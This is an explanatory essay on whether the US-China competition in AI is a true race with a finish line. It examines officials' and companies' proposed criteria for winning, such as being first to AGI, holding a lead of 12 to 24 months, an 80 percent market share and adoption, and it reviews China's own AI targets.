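# Does the US-China AI race have an end point, and what would winning mean?

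## What does it mean to call US-China competition in AI a race?

The AI race is the usual name for the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable AI systems and to get the most military and economic use out of them. American fears of losing such a race date from about 2017. "Winning" it has been the stated policy of the US government since 2025.

Private companies build most of the AI. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and Nvidia designs many of the chips they use. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. These companies compete over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training and running such models takes compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from advanced chips. The US government has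 tried hardest to hold China back on compute. In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced sweeping export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. There is no agreed test for it, and its definition varies, even between two papers that share authors. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a definition that covers only most cognitive tasks, and mentions that a few people think AGI is already here. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains.

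### What a race requires

In the strict sense, a race requires at least two rivals trying to reach the same goal state, a condition that each either has or hasn't met. It also requires a prize for arriving first, which gives them a reason to hurry. Rivals can compete fiercely without a goal state, but then their competition has no definite end.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point in a footnote, remarking that "there is no GDP race". Governments compare gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what their economies produce in a year, and care a good deal about who is ahead. But no level of GDP ends the comparison, and a country that falls behind in one decade can catch up in the next.

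AI competition might be different, on their account, because it might have a goal state. The candidate is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by motive: an actor races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI come mainly from the aim of getting there before others do. They then reconstruct the case for racing, which they reject, from four assumptions:

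- AGI, or something about as powerful, is technically feasible soon.
- Controlling AGI while competitors don't gives the controller a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing too, or probably will.

If the last assumption is false, there is much less reason to hurry. If the second is false, losing would not be a catastrophe, because the winner can't dominate the loser, who may eventually catch up.

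Granting all four, the two countries face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with a payoff table for two unnamed agents. Here it is with the countries filled in (the first number in each cell is the American payoff, and only the order of the numbers means anything):

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
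| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by not racing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by not racing. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. But racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, 4 rather than 3, only if arriving first brings something that staying level doesn't. Whether it does is in dispute, and the two philosophers doubt it. In 2025 they also doubted that an AGI race was under way at all, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still wrote that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

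Much of what people call the AI race is structured more like an arms race, in which each side accumulates weapons against the other and what counts as enough depends on what the rival has. An arms race can stop because of a treaty, exhaustion or war, but neither side can complete it by reaching a set target. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) put military AI in this category in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They add that talk of a race may help bring one about through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe.

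In ordinary economic rivalry, companies take customers from one another, but both economies can grow at once, and a leading firm can lose its lead the following year. Arbel and Tokson argue that an American lead in AI is worth having but is "not qualitatively different from a lead in any other globally competitive industry". They concede that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will find lasting ways to keep rivals out.

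These forms of competition overlap in practice. The same chips can train a model that its makers hope will lead to AGI, run targeting software for an army, and run a chatbot for paying customers. That may be part of why people call all of it a race. But showing that one form of competition has no finish line tells us little about the others. Arbel and Tokson argue convincingly that arms races and markets have none. On superintelligence, they allow that the strategic advantages are "potentially enormous", and object mainly that it would be reckless to build it before anyone knows how to make it safe. That is a serious objection to racing, but it doesn't show that the race has no finish line.

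### What American officials have said

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, named AGI as a target when it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire it. The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb.

The second Trump administration has preferred the word "dominance". A January 2025 executive order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats the speech as typical of the period. Vance has also warned that if America pauses for safety, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China).

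The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, carries the heading "Winning the Race" and opens with a quotation from Trump, who wants the United States to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting as national security adviser, call the plan "our roadmap to victory". The plan also compares the contest to the space race that the United States won. Trump promised at the launch that America was "going to win it", though Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* found no clear prize or finish line in any of this.

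A country has to maintain dominance year after year against a rival that keeps competing, whereas a runner finishes a race by crossing a line once. Competing for dominance therefore sounds much more like an arms race or a struggle for market share than like a race to the moon.

Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, also thinks the word "race" fits badly. In *The Bitter Lessons*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he says of the title "I don't love" it, and asks where the race is supposed to lead. He doesn't think anyone in either government or in the companies knows. He would prefer to call it an "unbounded, multi-dimensional" competition, though he acknowledges that this would not fit well on a title page. He still thinks it probably helps to get wherever this is going first, and he is confident that the relevant officials understand the difference between a race and this kind of competition.

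The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", calls the transformation of warfare "a race" (Department of War, 2026). It was signed by Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the memo says the race will last "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", which means it has no expected end. Hegseth still spoke of winning in his launch statement, quoted in New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*: "We will win this race by becoming an AI-first warfighting force". But that describes a reform of the American military, and China could make the same reform a year later.

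Trump's remarks about the race became more frequent and shorter over the summer of 2026. In early July he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", and that the United States was already "substantially number one", as reported in IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). The remark leaves open whether winning requires anything more than being ahead. If it does not, the United States had, by his account, already won. Later that month he said that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win, period", according to IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026).

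The best-known version came from Trump in September. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that when reporters asked him about this the next day, Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Rendall and colleagues quote the capitalized form, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", from a *New York Times* story of September 14. That same day, Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that made only China happy, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

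Read literally, the slogan is close to a tautology. It sets the stakes as high as possible but leaves out what a country would have to do or possess to count as the winner. Democrats have used similar language. Senator Chuck Schumer, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, expects America to "fall behind everywhere" if it trails China in AI.

### Who promoted the idea, and why

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman asked a group of American intelligence officials for billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, saying Beijing had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a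 privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the military and had contracts to win, pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Transformer reports awards over this period of up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for a single Scale AI deal. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a California safety-testing bill in 2024, arguing that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an influential essay urging a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, and soon afterwards started a hedge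 fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers.

Some promoters of the race framing clearly believe the reasons they give for it. Amodei has argued that if China builds powerful AI first, it "could surpass us economically and militarily", and that democracies should therefore restrict its access to chips. Alex Karp of Palantir holds that either America or its adversaries will own AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI says the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world". The Biden administration's chip policy also reflected a common worry among its advisers that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance.

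The lobbying history doesn't refute the idea of a race, because a profitable belief can still be true. (Transformer also has a stake. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, financed several of the groups that shaped Biden-era policy.) But the history does show how little the word "race" commits anyone to. Anthropic wants to win by denying China chips. Nvidia, whose business is selling chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", so the two companies can't have the same end point in mind. By September 2026, some of the people who had done most to spread the idea of a race were trying to qualify it. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

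### "Super Intelligence" in White House usage

The US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", is easy to mistake for a claim that the race is nearly over. Trump announced on September 22, 2026 that the government would start using the term (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). The order followed a week later and applies to agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". The signatures of six technology leaders, including Amodei and Zuckerberg, appear beside Trump's (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

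Trump's order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but keeps its legal definition. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that this definition covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which would include a program that recommends films. An American official who says the country leads in Super Intelligence is therefore claiming only that it leads in AI. Trump also gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. In the meantime, agencies mix the two terms, sometimes on a single web page, and California's governor has ordered the state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Spelling roughly indicates whether a writer means the White House's term or the industry's, since the industry generally writes "superintelligence"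 as one word and the White House writes it as two, with capitals.

The technical sense remains, and in that sense the race might have a real end. A finish line would have to be a state that one country could reach, that both could in principle recognize, and that the rival could not undo by getting there later or by continuing to compete. Being ahead on a given day wouldn't be enough, and neither would achieving a first that the other side repeats a few months later. Does any such state exist in AI?

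## What would count as winning?

None of the criteria for victory that American officials, companies and analysts have put forward marks an end point. To settle the competition for good, a state of affairs would have to meet four conditions:

- Both sides can observe it. A country that doesn't know it has lost will keep competing.
- It happens at a datable moment.
- Only one side can have it.
- It lasts.

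Checkmate meets all four. Having the world's largest economy fails the last.

The first condition is the most debatable. A country could in principle win in secret, and its rival would find out only when the winner used its advantage. But until then the rival would keep racing, so the winner couldn't safely stop either.

Seven criteria recur in the American debate, and most of their proponents are officials or AI companies. An exception is Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues that the measure that matters is how widely AI spreads through an economy.

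| Criterion | Proposed by | Can both sides observe it? | Datable? | Only one side can have it? | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being first to AGI | US-China commission | No | No | Being first, yes; AGI itself, no | Only if it brings a decisive strategic advantage |
| A lead of 12 to 24 months | Anthropic | Roughly | No | Yes | No, unless the lead feeds itself |
| 80 percent of the world on one AI stack | David Sacks | Depends on the count | Yes, once someone fixes the count | Yes, within one layer of the stack | No |
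| Adoption across the economy | Graylin | Mostly | Only against a set target | No | Largely, but the rival's lasts too |
| Military integration | Pete Hegseth | Barely, short of war | No | No | No |
| Setting global standards | *AI Action Plan* | Formal standards, yes | Formal standards, yes | Not necessarily | Until the next revision |
| Domestic resilience | Anthropic | Mostly when it fails | No | No | No |

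### Being first to AGI

The US-China commission wanted a crash program to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* sets a later goal, superintelligence, which he expects to give "a decisive military advantage". In October 2025, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked, "how will we know when AGI has been achieved?" Companies keep releasing more sophisticated models, he points out in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, and it might not be obvious which one first reaches AGI.

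Definitions of AGI don't help much. METR, an organization that tests AI models, quotes a 1997 definition from work on international security in its briefing *AGI*. It requires systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Froman's definition adds that the AI must improve itself. A model that proves theorems but can't run a warehouse might meet one of the looser definitions and still fall short of the 1997 one for years. A few people think AGI is already here, but neither government has declared the race over.

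Two American companies, Microsoft and OpenAI, had to deal with this problem in a contract. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, so a lot of money depended on when AGI happened and who could declare it. Under an agreement OpenAI announced in October 2025, OpenAI could declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, so they would expire even if the panel never reached a verdict. The clause ended in April 2026, according to a history of it by the programmer Simon Willison.

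Those companies were partners, with an agreed definition and courts to enforce their deal. The United States and China have neither, and it is hard to think of a panel whose verdict both would accept. Each would have reasons to dispute the other's claim or to keep quiet about its own success.

Rivals also can't test a model they don't have access to. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Chinese observers still noticed, and one cybersecurity analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. So a rival can recognize a particular capability without using the model, at least when its developer announces it. AGI is much harder to recognize because a rival would have to judge nearly all of a model's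 capabilities at once.

Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, recommends giving up the term and naming the specific milestone that is supposed to change everything, such as fully automated AI research. That would be an improvement because a government could then say what it was looking for, though a company could still automate its research in secret.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that if AGI were such a momentous milestone, it would be obvious when someone had built it. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI, on whatever definition, would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. That seems right, but reaching AGI early could still matter. It mattered a great deal which countries industrialized first, even though historians can't name the day the Industrial Revolution began. Their argument does rule out a race that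 ends on the day somebody reaches AGI.

Froman also asks whether reaching AGI first would matter, even if the two governments could agree on the day it happened. If both countries are going to get AGI, perhaps six months apart, what would happen in those six months to put the winner in "a categorically different situation"? A decisive strategic advantage would do so, since by definition it lasts and only one side can have it. Whether AGI or superintelligence could provide one is the most important question in the debate. If neither could, the second country would get AGI about six months later and the competition would continue.

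### Holding a lead of a stated length

Anthropic has proposed a goal that doesn't depend on recognizing AGI. Its *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028.

In the good scenario, Congress and the administration have closed the loopholes in export controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American company makes a big advance in 2028, China gets something similar in 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell almost only to a narrow group of autocracies, and the US has leverage over China on AI governance and trade.

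In the bad scenario, American policymakers have taken no further action or have loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing has quickly adopted them in the economy and the armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba are winning customers in poorer countries with cheap but second-tier models. The United States developed the technology first but has gained no security advantage from it.

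The goal meets the condition of exclusivity, because only one country can be 12 months ahead on a given measure. Whether it has been met is harder to observe. Analysts can measure a lead in retrospect by finding the age of the American model that the best Chinese model now matches. But the good scenario is a claim about what China won't have until 2029 or 2030, which nobody can confirm in 2028. Anthropic puts the current lead at "at least several months" and says such estimates are uncertain. If the estimate for 2028 were 13 months, give or take three, the United States might or might not have met the goal.

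This kind of lead isn't permanent either. If China is 24 months behind, it will have the same capabilities in 24 months. Anthropic values the lead because democracies could use that time to, for example, write the rules for AI, strengthen their computer networks and bargain with Beijing.

It also argues that the lead would feed itself. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and frontier models will increasingly help build their successors. Abroad, better AI attracts allies, and more allies mean a bigger market and a stronger coalition. The first half of this depends on how far AI can speed up AI research. The second half sits awkwardly with Anthropic's own bad scenario, where American models are still the best and a growing share of customers buys Chinese ones because they are cheaper. Being ahead evidently doesn't guarantee the market. (Anthropic competes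 with the Chinese labs and would gain commercially from the policies it recommends.)

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can also use their lead to slow down AI development, but only by as much as their companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard (2026) quotes the essay in *The Race to What?* and agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more factories and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect or repair. On Amodei's account, a country that uses a 12-month lead for safety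 testing has used it sensibly, but it is no longer ahead when the testing is done.

### Eighty percent of the world

The best-known numerical test of winning comes from David Sacks, who was then Trump's adviser on AI. At an Amazon Web Services event in Washington on June 10, 2025, he said that if American technology in five years is "80 percent of global compute, that's winning in my view", according to MeriTalk. He also listed three components of winning: out-innovating the competition, building the most infrastructure and having the largest ecosystem of partners and users.

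Five weeks later, in Pittsburgh, he applied the 80 percent to "market share" instead. He said that America will have won if its companies hold that much, and will have done something very wrong if Huawei does, according to Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025). In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, and Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND quote a third version, in which winning means that 80 percent of the world "uses the American tech stack". The stack is everything needed to supply AI, from chips and data centers to models and applications.

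The United States could pass the 80 percent mark on its share of the world's computing power, sales or users while missing it on the other two.

The United States does best when winning is measured by chips. Nvidia alone has roughly 85 percent of the world market for the processors that train frontier models, according to Fortune (2026), and it isn't the only American company designing AI chips. By that measure the United States has already won, almost four years early, though nobody in Washington has suggested stopping. The chips are American only in that American companies design them. Anthropic's list of the firms behind the technology includes TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands.

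The figure is lower when measured by control of computing power. Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) puts American firms' share at roughly 70 percent and Chinese firms' at about 10 percent. That is an enormous advantage, but it falls short of Sacks's threshold for winning.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that winning comes down to market share in both chips and models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). He told an Axios event that week that one way to measure this might be to count tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) calls counting them "much easier said than done", particularly for Chinese usage, and suggests treating it as an aspiration.

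Later events support this. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, publishes token counts. In its April 2026 ranking, four of the six most-used models were Chinese, and Graylin cites this as a ranking of use "globally". In June, The News International's *Chinese AI models overtake ChatGPT, Google's Gemini in global usage* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only American company in the top five. Taken at face value, these rankings meant that the United States was losing.

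But the investment firm Activant Capital estimates that OpenRouter handles only 5 to 10 percent of the world's tokens. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately startups trying things out, while large companies mostly buy AI through the big cloud providers, whose tokens aren't in OpenRouter's data. Even 5 percent may be too high, because Activant also reports that a single hosting company, Fireworks, says it processes about nine times OpenRouter's daily volume. If both figures were right, Fireworks alone would process 45 to 90 percent of the world's tokens, which is hard to believe.

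Downloads favor China as well. Graylin reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times and that developers have made over 180,000 further models from them. But downloads don't measure use, since one copy may serve a national health system while another sits unused on a laptop. Chatbot use favors the US. The investment site Trendlyne gave ChatGPT nearly 80 percent of the world market in June 2025, though that figure is old and rough, and it counts someone who uses the product once a month the same as a company that depends on it.

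Choosing one count wouldn't settle who is winning, because a single product can combine American and Chinese technology. The American company Cursor sells an AI coding tool whose model, Composer 2, turned out to be an adapted version of Kimi K2.5, from China's Moonshot AI. If a programmer in Brazil uses it on Nvidia chips, the application and the chips are American and the model is Chinese. Graylin notes that most Chinese models are designed to run on Nvidia chips. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* divides the system into layers of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The US and China could each have 80 percent of a different layer.

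A policy that helps the US on one count can hurt it on another. Amodei argues that selling American chips to China is self-defeating, since Chinese labs use them to build better models. Krishnan replies that the sales take revenue away from Huawei and slow it down. Both could be right, in which case the same sales raise the American share of chips but lower its share of models.

However it is counted, a market share of 80 percent can fall, because one government's decision can close a large part of the market. In September 2025 Beijing told China's big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. In December Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, but the Chinese government made its companies seek approval to buy it. In spring 2026 Graylin cited remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that there had been no sales so far.

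Models are even easier to replace. In Jacob Sweet's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), Harvard economist Jason Furman says earlier internet companies could dominate because of network effects: "If you were on Facebook, I needed to be on Facebook." Chatbots don't work that way, since one person can use ChatGPT while a colleague uses Claude, and switching is fairly easy. Chips are harder to replace than models. Companies don't usually replace the chips in a new data center because a rival's processor got cheaper, so a share of the hardware market probably lasts longer than a share of token usage. But it isn't permanent. Graylin reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu are already adapting models to Chinese chips.

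Sacks seems to have understood this. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that in August 2025 he welcomed the close competition among five American companies at the frontier, with no single model dominating, and added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". By June 2026 Fortune was calling him the former AI czar. His five-year window ends in June 2030, and even if American technology has an 80 percent share by some measure then, Chinese companies will presumably keep competing.

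### Adoption, military use, standards and stability

Graylin's case for adoption starts with price. He says the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. When good AI is cheap and plentiful, he argues, the advantage shifts from whoever builds the best model to whoever uses AI best. Furman makes a similar point by comparing AI models to cars. If companies build cars that go 300, then 400, then 500 miles an hour, he says, the difference matters to racing drivers and hardly anyone else. He makes exceptions for cyber operations and espionage, where the second-best model may not work.

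Adoption may well matter more for economic growth than leading at the frontier. But it is a poor test of who has won a race, because both countries can achieve it, just as both electrified without either losing. Froman reports that Chinese planners want AI embedded across 70 percent of key sectors by 2027 and all of them by 2035. If they succeed, the result will be visible and even datable, but it won't stop the United States from reaching 100 percent too.

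Military integration, which is Hegseth's aim, is mostly hidden because neither country can see very far into the other's command systems. It would be hard to tell who was ahead without a war. Graylin shows why integration is worth judging separately from progress at the frontier. Getting a commercial model approved for classified American military use can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that planners of the 2026 operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If the reports are right, the US military was working with AI further behind the American frontier than Chinese labs were. Approval delays could cancel out the 12-month lead Anthropic hopes for. A faster approval process could restore it, though China can reform its procurement too.

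The *AI Action Plan* says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson). "Standards" could mean at least three things. Sacks used the word for whatever most people buy, which he said could be measured by market share, so this is the same as the 80 percent criterion. It could also mean formal technical standards, the documents that let different companies' products work together. Governments and companies adopt these on a known date, but they may later revise them, or other countries may adopt different ones. Anthropic means something broader, the "values, rules, and norms" of a future with AI. These may be the most important of the three, but nobody could say when a country had finished setting them.

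Anthropic's remaining criterion is resilience, or which countries "sustain political stability through the economic transition". Anthropic calls this important but sets it aside. World Bank data cited by Graylin suggest why it belongs on the list. They put more than 60 percent of the American workforce in jobs exposed to AI, against about 40 percent in China. Exposure doesn't necessarily mean unemployment, though, and a rich country can do more for people who lose their jobs.

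The Soviet collapse ended the Cold War, and the collapse of either the US or Chinese government would also be visible and have a clear date. But no American official has proposed Chinese state failure as a goal of AI policy, and a new government in Beijing would inherit the same engineers and data centers.

### Several contests at once

Because no single criterion works, some analysts describe several races between the United States and China instead of one. Kahl and Mitre count five. The first four are to innovate, to bring AI into national security agencies, to spread it through the economy while managing the disruption, and to build the technology the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a "race to the bottom", in which both sides cut corners on safety and make a disaster more likely. The aim there is to avoid racing at all. Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in innovation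 and a more precarious position elsewhere. They argue that as frontier models become easier to obtain, being first may not be decisive, and the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the "broader contest".

In 2025, Kahl and Mitre gave advice on how to win. By January 2026, in *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl doubted that anyone would. He saw the competition splitting into models, computing infrastructure, global influence over technology and standards, and AI in physical machines, and an edge in one didn't automatically carry over to the others. He expected "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American companies ahead in advanced AI services and Chinese companies gaining ground in cheaper exports and in robots, factories and infrastructure. He thought Trump's decision on the H200 made this more likely because it let China have good enough computing power.

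Anthropic lists four fronts: intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience. It ranks intelligence first because better models drive the rest, but adds that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. Anthropic also concedes that the word "race" "can give the false impression that there is a finish line", and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" instead. The concession is striking in a document that warns of a "neck-and-neck race". The document ends by hoping that democracies "are winning in 2028", not that they will have won by then.

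Graylin distinguishes four kinds of race, each with different rules. A simple race is a sprint to a benchmark, with a clear finish line and one winner, but in AI the benchmark leader changes almost monthly and gains no lasting advantage. In an arms race, each side relies on secrecy and on denying the other access, which he thinks can't contain a technology that spreads this fast. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners. A platform race is an "infinite game" in which each side tries to get other people to build on its technology. He believes Washington is investing in the first two and Beijing increasingly in the other two.

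Furman's last category is less open-ended than he suggests. Google in search and Facebook in social networking won platform races in the ordinary sense and kept their positions for a long time. Network effects made that possible, and Furman argues that AI so far doesn't have them. If it acquires them, say because personal assistants work better when everyone's assistant comes from the same company, an AI platform race could have a lasting winner.

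These lists describe the competition much better than the word "race" does, but they make victory harder to define. To combine the parts into one result, we would have to decide how many robot-equipped factories are worth a six-month lead in models. If the United States led on intelligence and distribution, and China on domestic adoption and resilience, we couldn't determine a winner using Anthropic's scheme, even with intelligence ranked first. A US lead on every front would be a clearer victory, but China would still be trying to catch up on all of them.

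### Targets that aren't finish lines

Officials might reasonably answer that they need a target anyway. Congress can't judge whether export controls are working without some idea of what they are for, and "stay ahead" is too vague to guide a budget. Sacks's number is also useful because it can be missed, and few politicians say in advance what would count as their failure. In one version of the remark, reported by CIO Dive, he told an audience that if Huawei has 80 percent of the market in five years, "that means we lost".

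This is a good argument for having targets, but a target need not be a finish line. Many central banks aim for inflation of 2 percent. They use the target to decide when to act, and the public can use it to judge whether they are doing their job. Central bankers expect to keep managing inflation after it reaches 2 percent. An 80 percent share or a 12-month lead could work in the same way.

Some people who want the United States to compete hard already think in these terms. The writer Dan Wang, in an excerpt from the Lowy Institute, would rather both countries "win the AI future" than win the race, which he says has no clear end point and no medal for coming first. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, calls the competition "decadal" and wants the United States to "run faster", but does not say what would allow it to stop. A commentary in Just Security (2025) sensibly urges America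 to pace itself like a marathon runner instead of a sprinter, though that comparison still implies an end point.

Whether victory would be permanent affects what a government can justify. If permanent victory is two years away, it may make sense to skip safety tests, suspend ordinary regulation and borrow heavily, because the emergency will end. But a government can't rely on emergency measures to keep a lead it must defend every year, and a 24-month lead in 2028 would need defending in 2029.

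Targets can also be based on what a country can withstand. Bauschard's example of a dangerous gap was a Chinese cyberattack that American systems couldn't detect, counter or recover from. Closing that gap is a definite goal that engineers could test against and Congress could fund. China could set the same goal for defending against American attacks, and both countries could meet it.

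## Is China competing for the same goal?

Judging by its plans and spending, the Chinese government is competing mainly to spread AI through its own economy and to stop depending on American technology. Several of China's best AI companies want AGI, and the state sponsors an institute devoted to it, but there is little public evidence that the government is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before the United States does. If it isn't, there may be no US-China race to superintelligence.

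### What Beijing has set as targets

The State Council's 2017 AI plan is the Chinese document that Americans bring up most. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls it "a fixture of practically every Congressional briefing" on the subject. Some of it does sound like a race, such as the line about building "China's first-mover advantage", which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge AI governance researcher, quoted in his 2019 talk *AGI: Racing and cooperating*.

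The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. These dates don't give the race an end point, because there is no agreed test for being the main center of innovation, and a country that leads in 2030 can later fall behind.

The State Council's plan also set a target that is easier to check, a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) by 2030. *How China Caught Up on AI* (Campbell, 2026) puts the industry at $160 to $170 billion in 2025. Estimates depend on what counts as "core", but if this one is about right, China met the target five years early, and neither government acted as if the race had ended.

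In August 2025 Beijing launched the AI Plus initiative, whose directive sets a 90 percent target for the use of smart devices and AI agents by 2030. Campbell describes the target more broadly, as integrating AI into 90 percent of China's economy. It isn't obvious how officials will count use. According to Transformer, the planners left out AGI and superintelligence, and their most urgent concerns were economic growth and China's demographic problems. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which took decades to shift power between countries.

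China's current five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI. It says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a cautious phrase that Transformer takes to mean Beijing hasn't committed to any particular approach. The Chinese term is also closer to "general-purpose AI" and less suggestive of a turning point in history than the English one. The planners were more definite about "embodied AI" (robots, self-driving cars and other machines that act in the physical world), which they made a target industry, as Kyle Chan notes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A draft of the plan also set ambitious targets for "independent and controllable" innovation, meaning technology that Washington can't cut off.

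Xi Jinping's recent speeches fit these plans. In November 2026, at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he told business leaders about factory and farm robots, autonomous driving and drone delivery, and called China "a super-sized innovation testing ground" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*). The next day, he urged other heads of government to "encourage the broad application of AI" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). These speeches are weak evidence by themselves, because Xi was talking to trading partners at a trade summit and would have talked about growth whatever he privately wanted from AI.

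### The argument that Americans constructed the race

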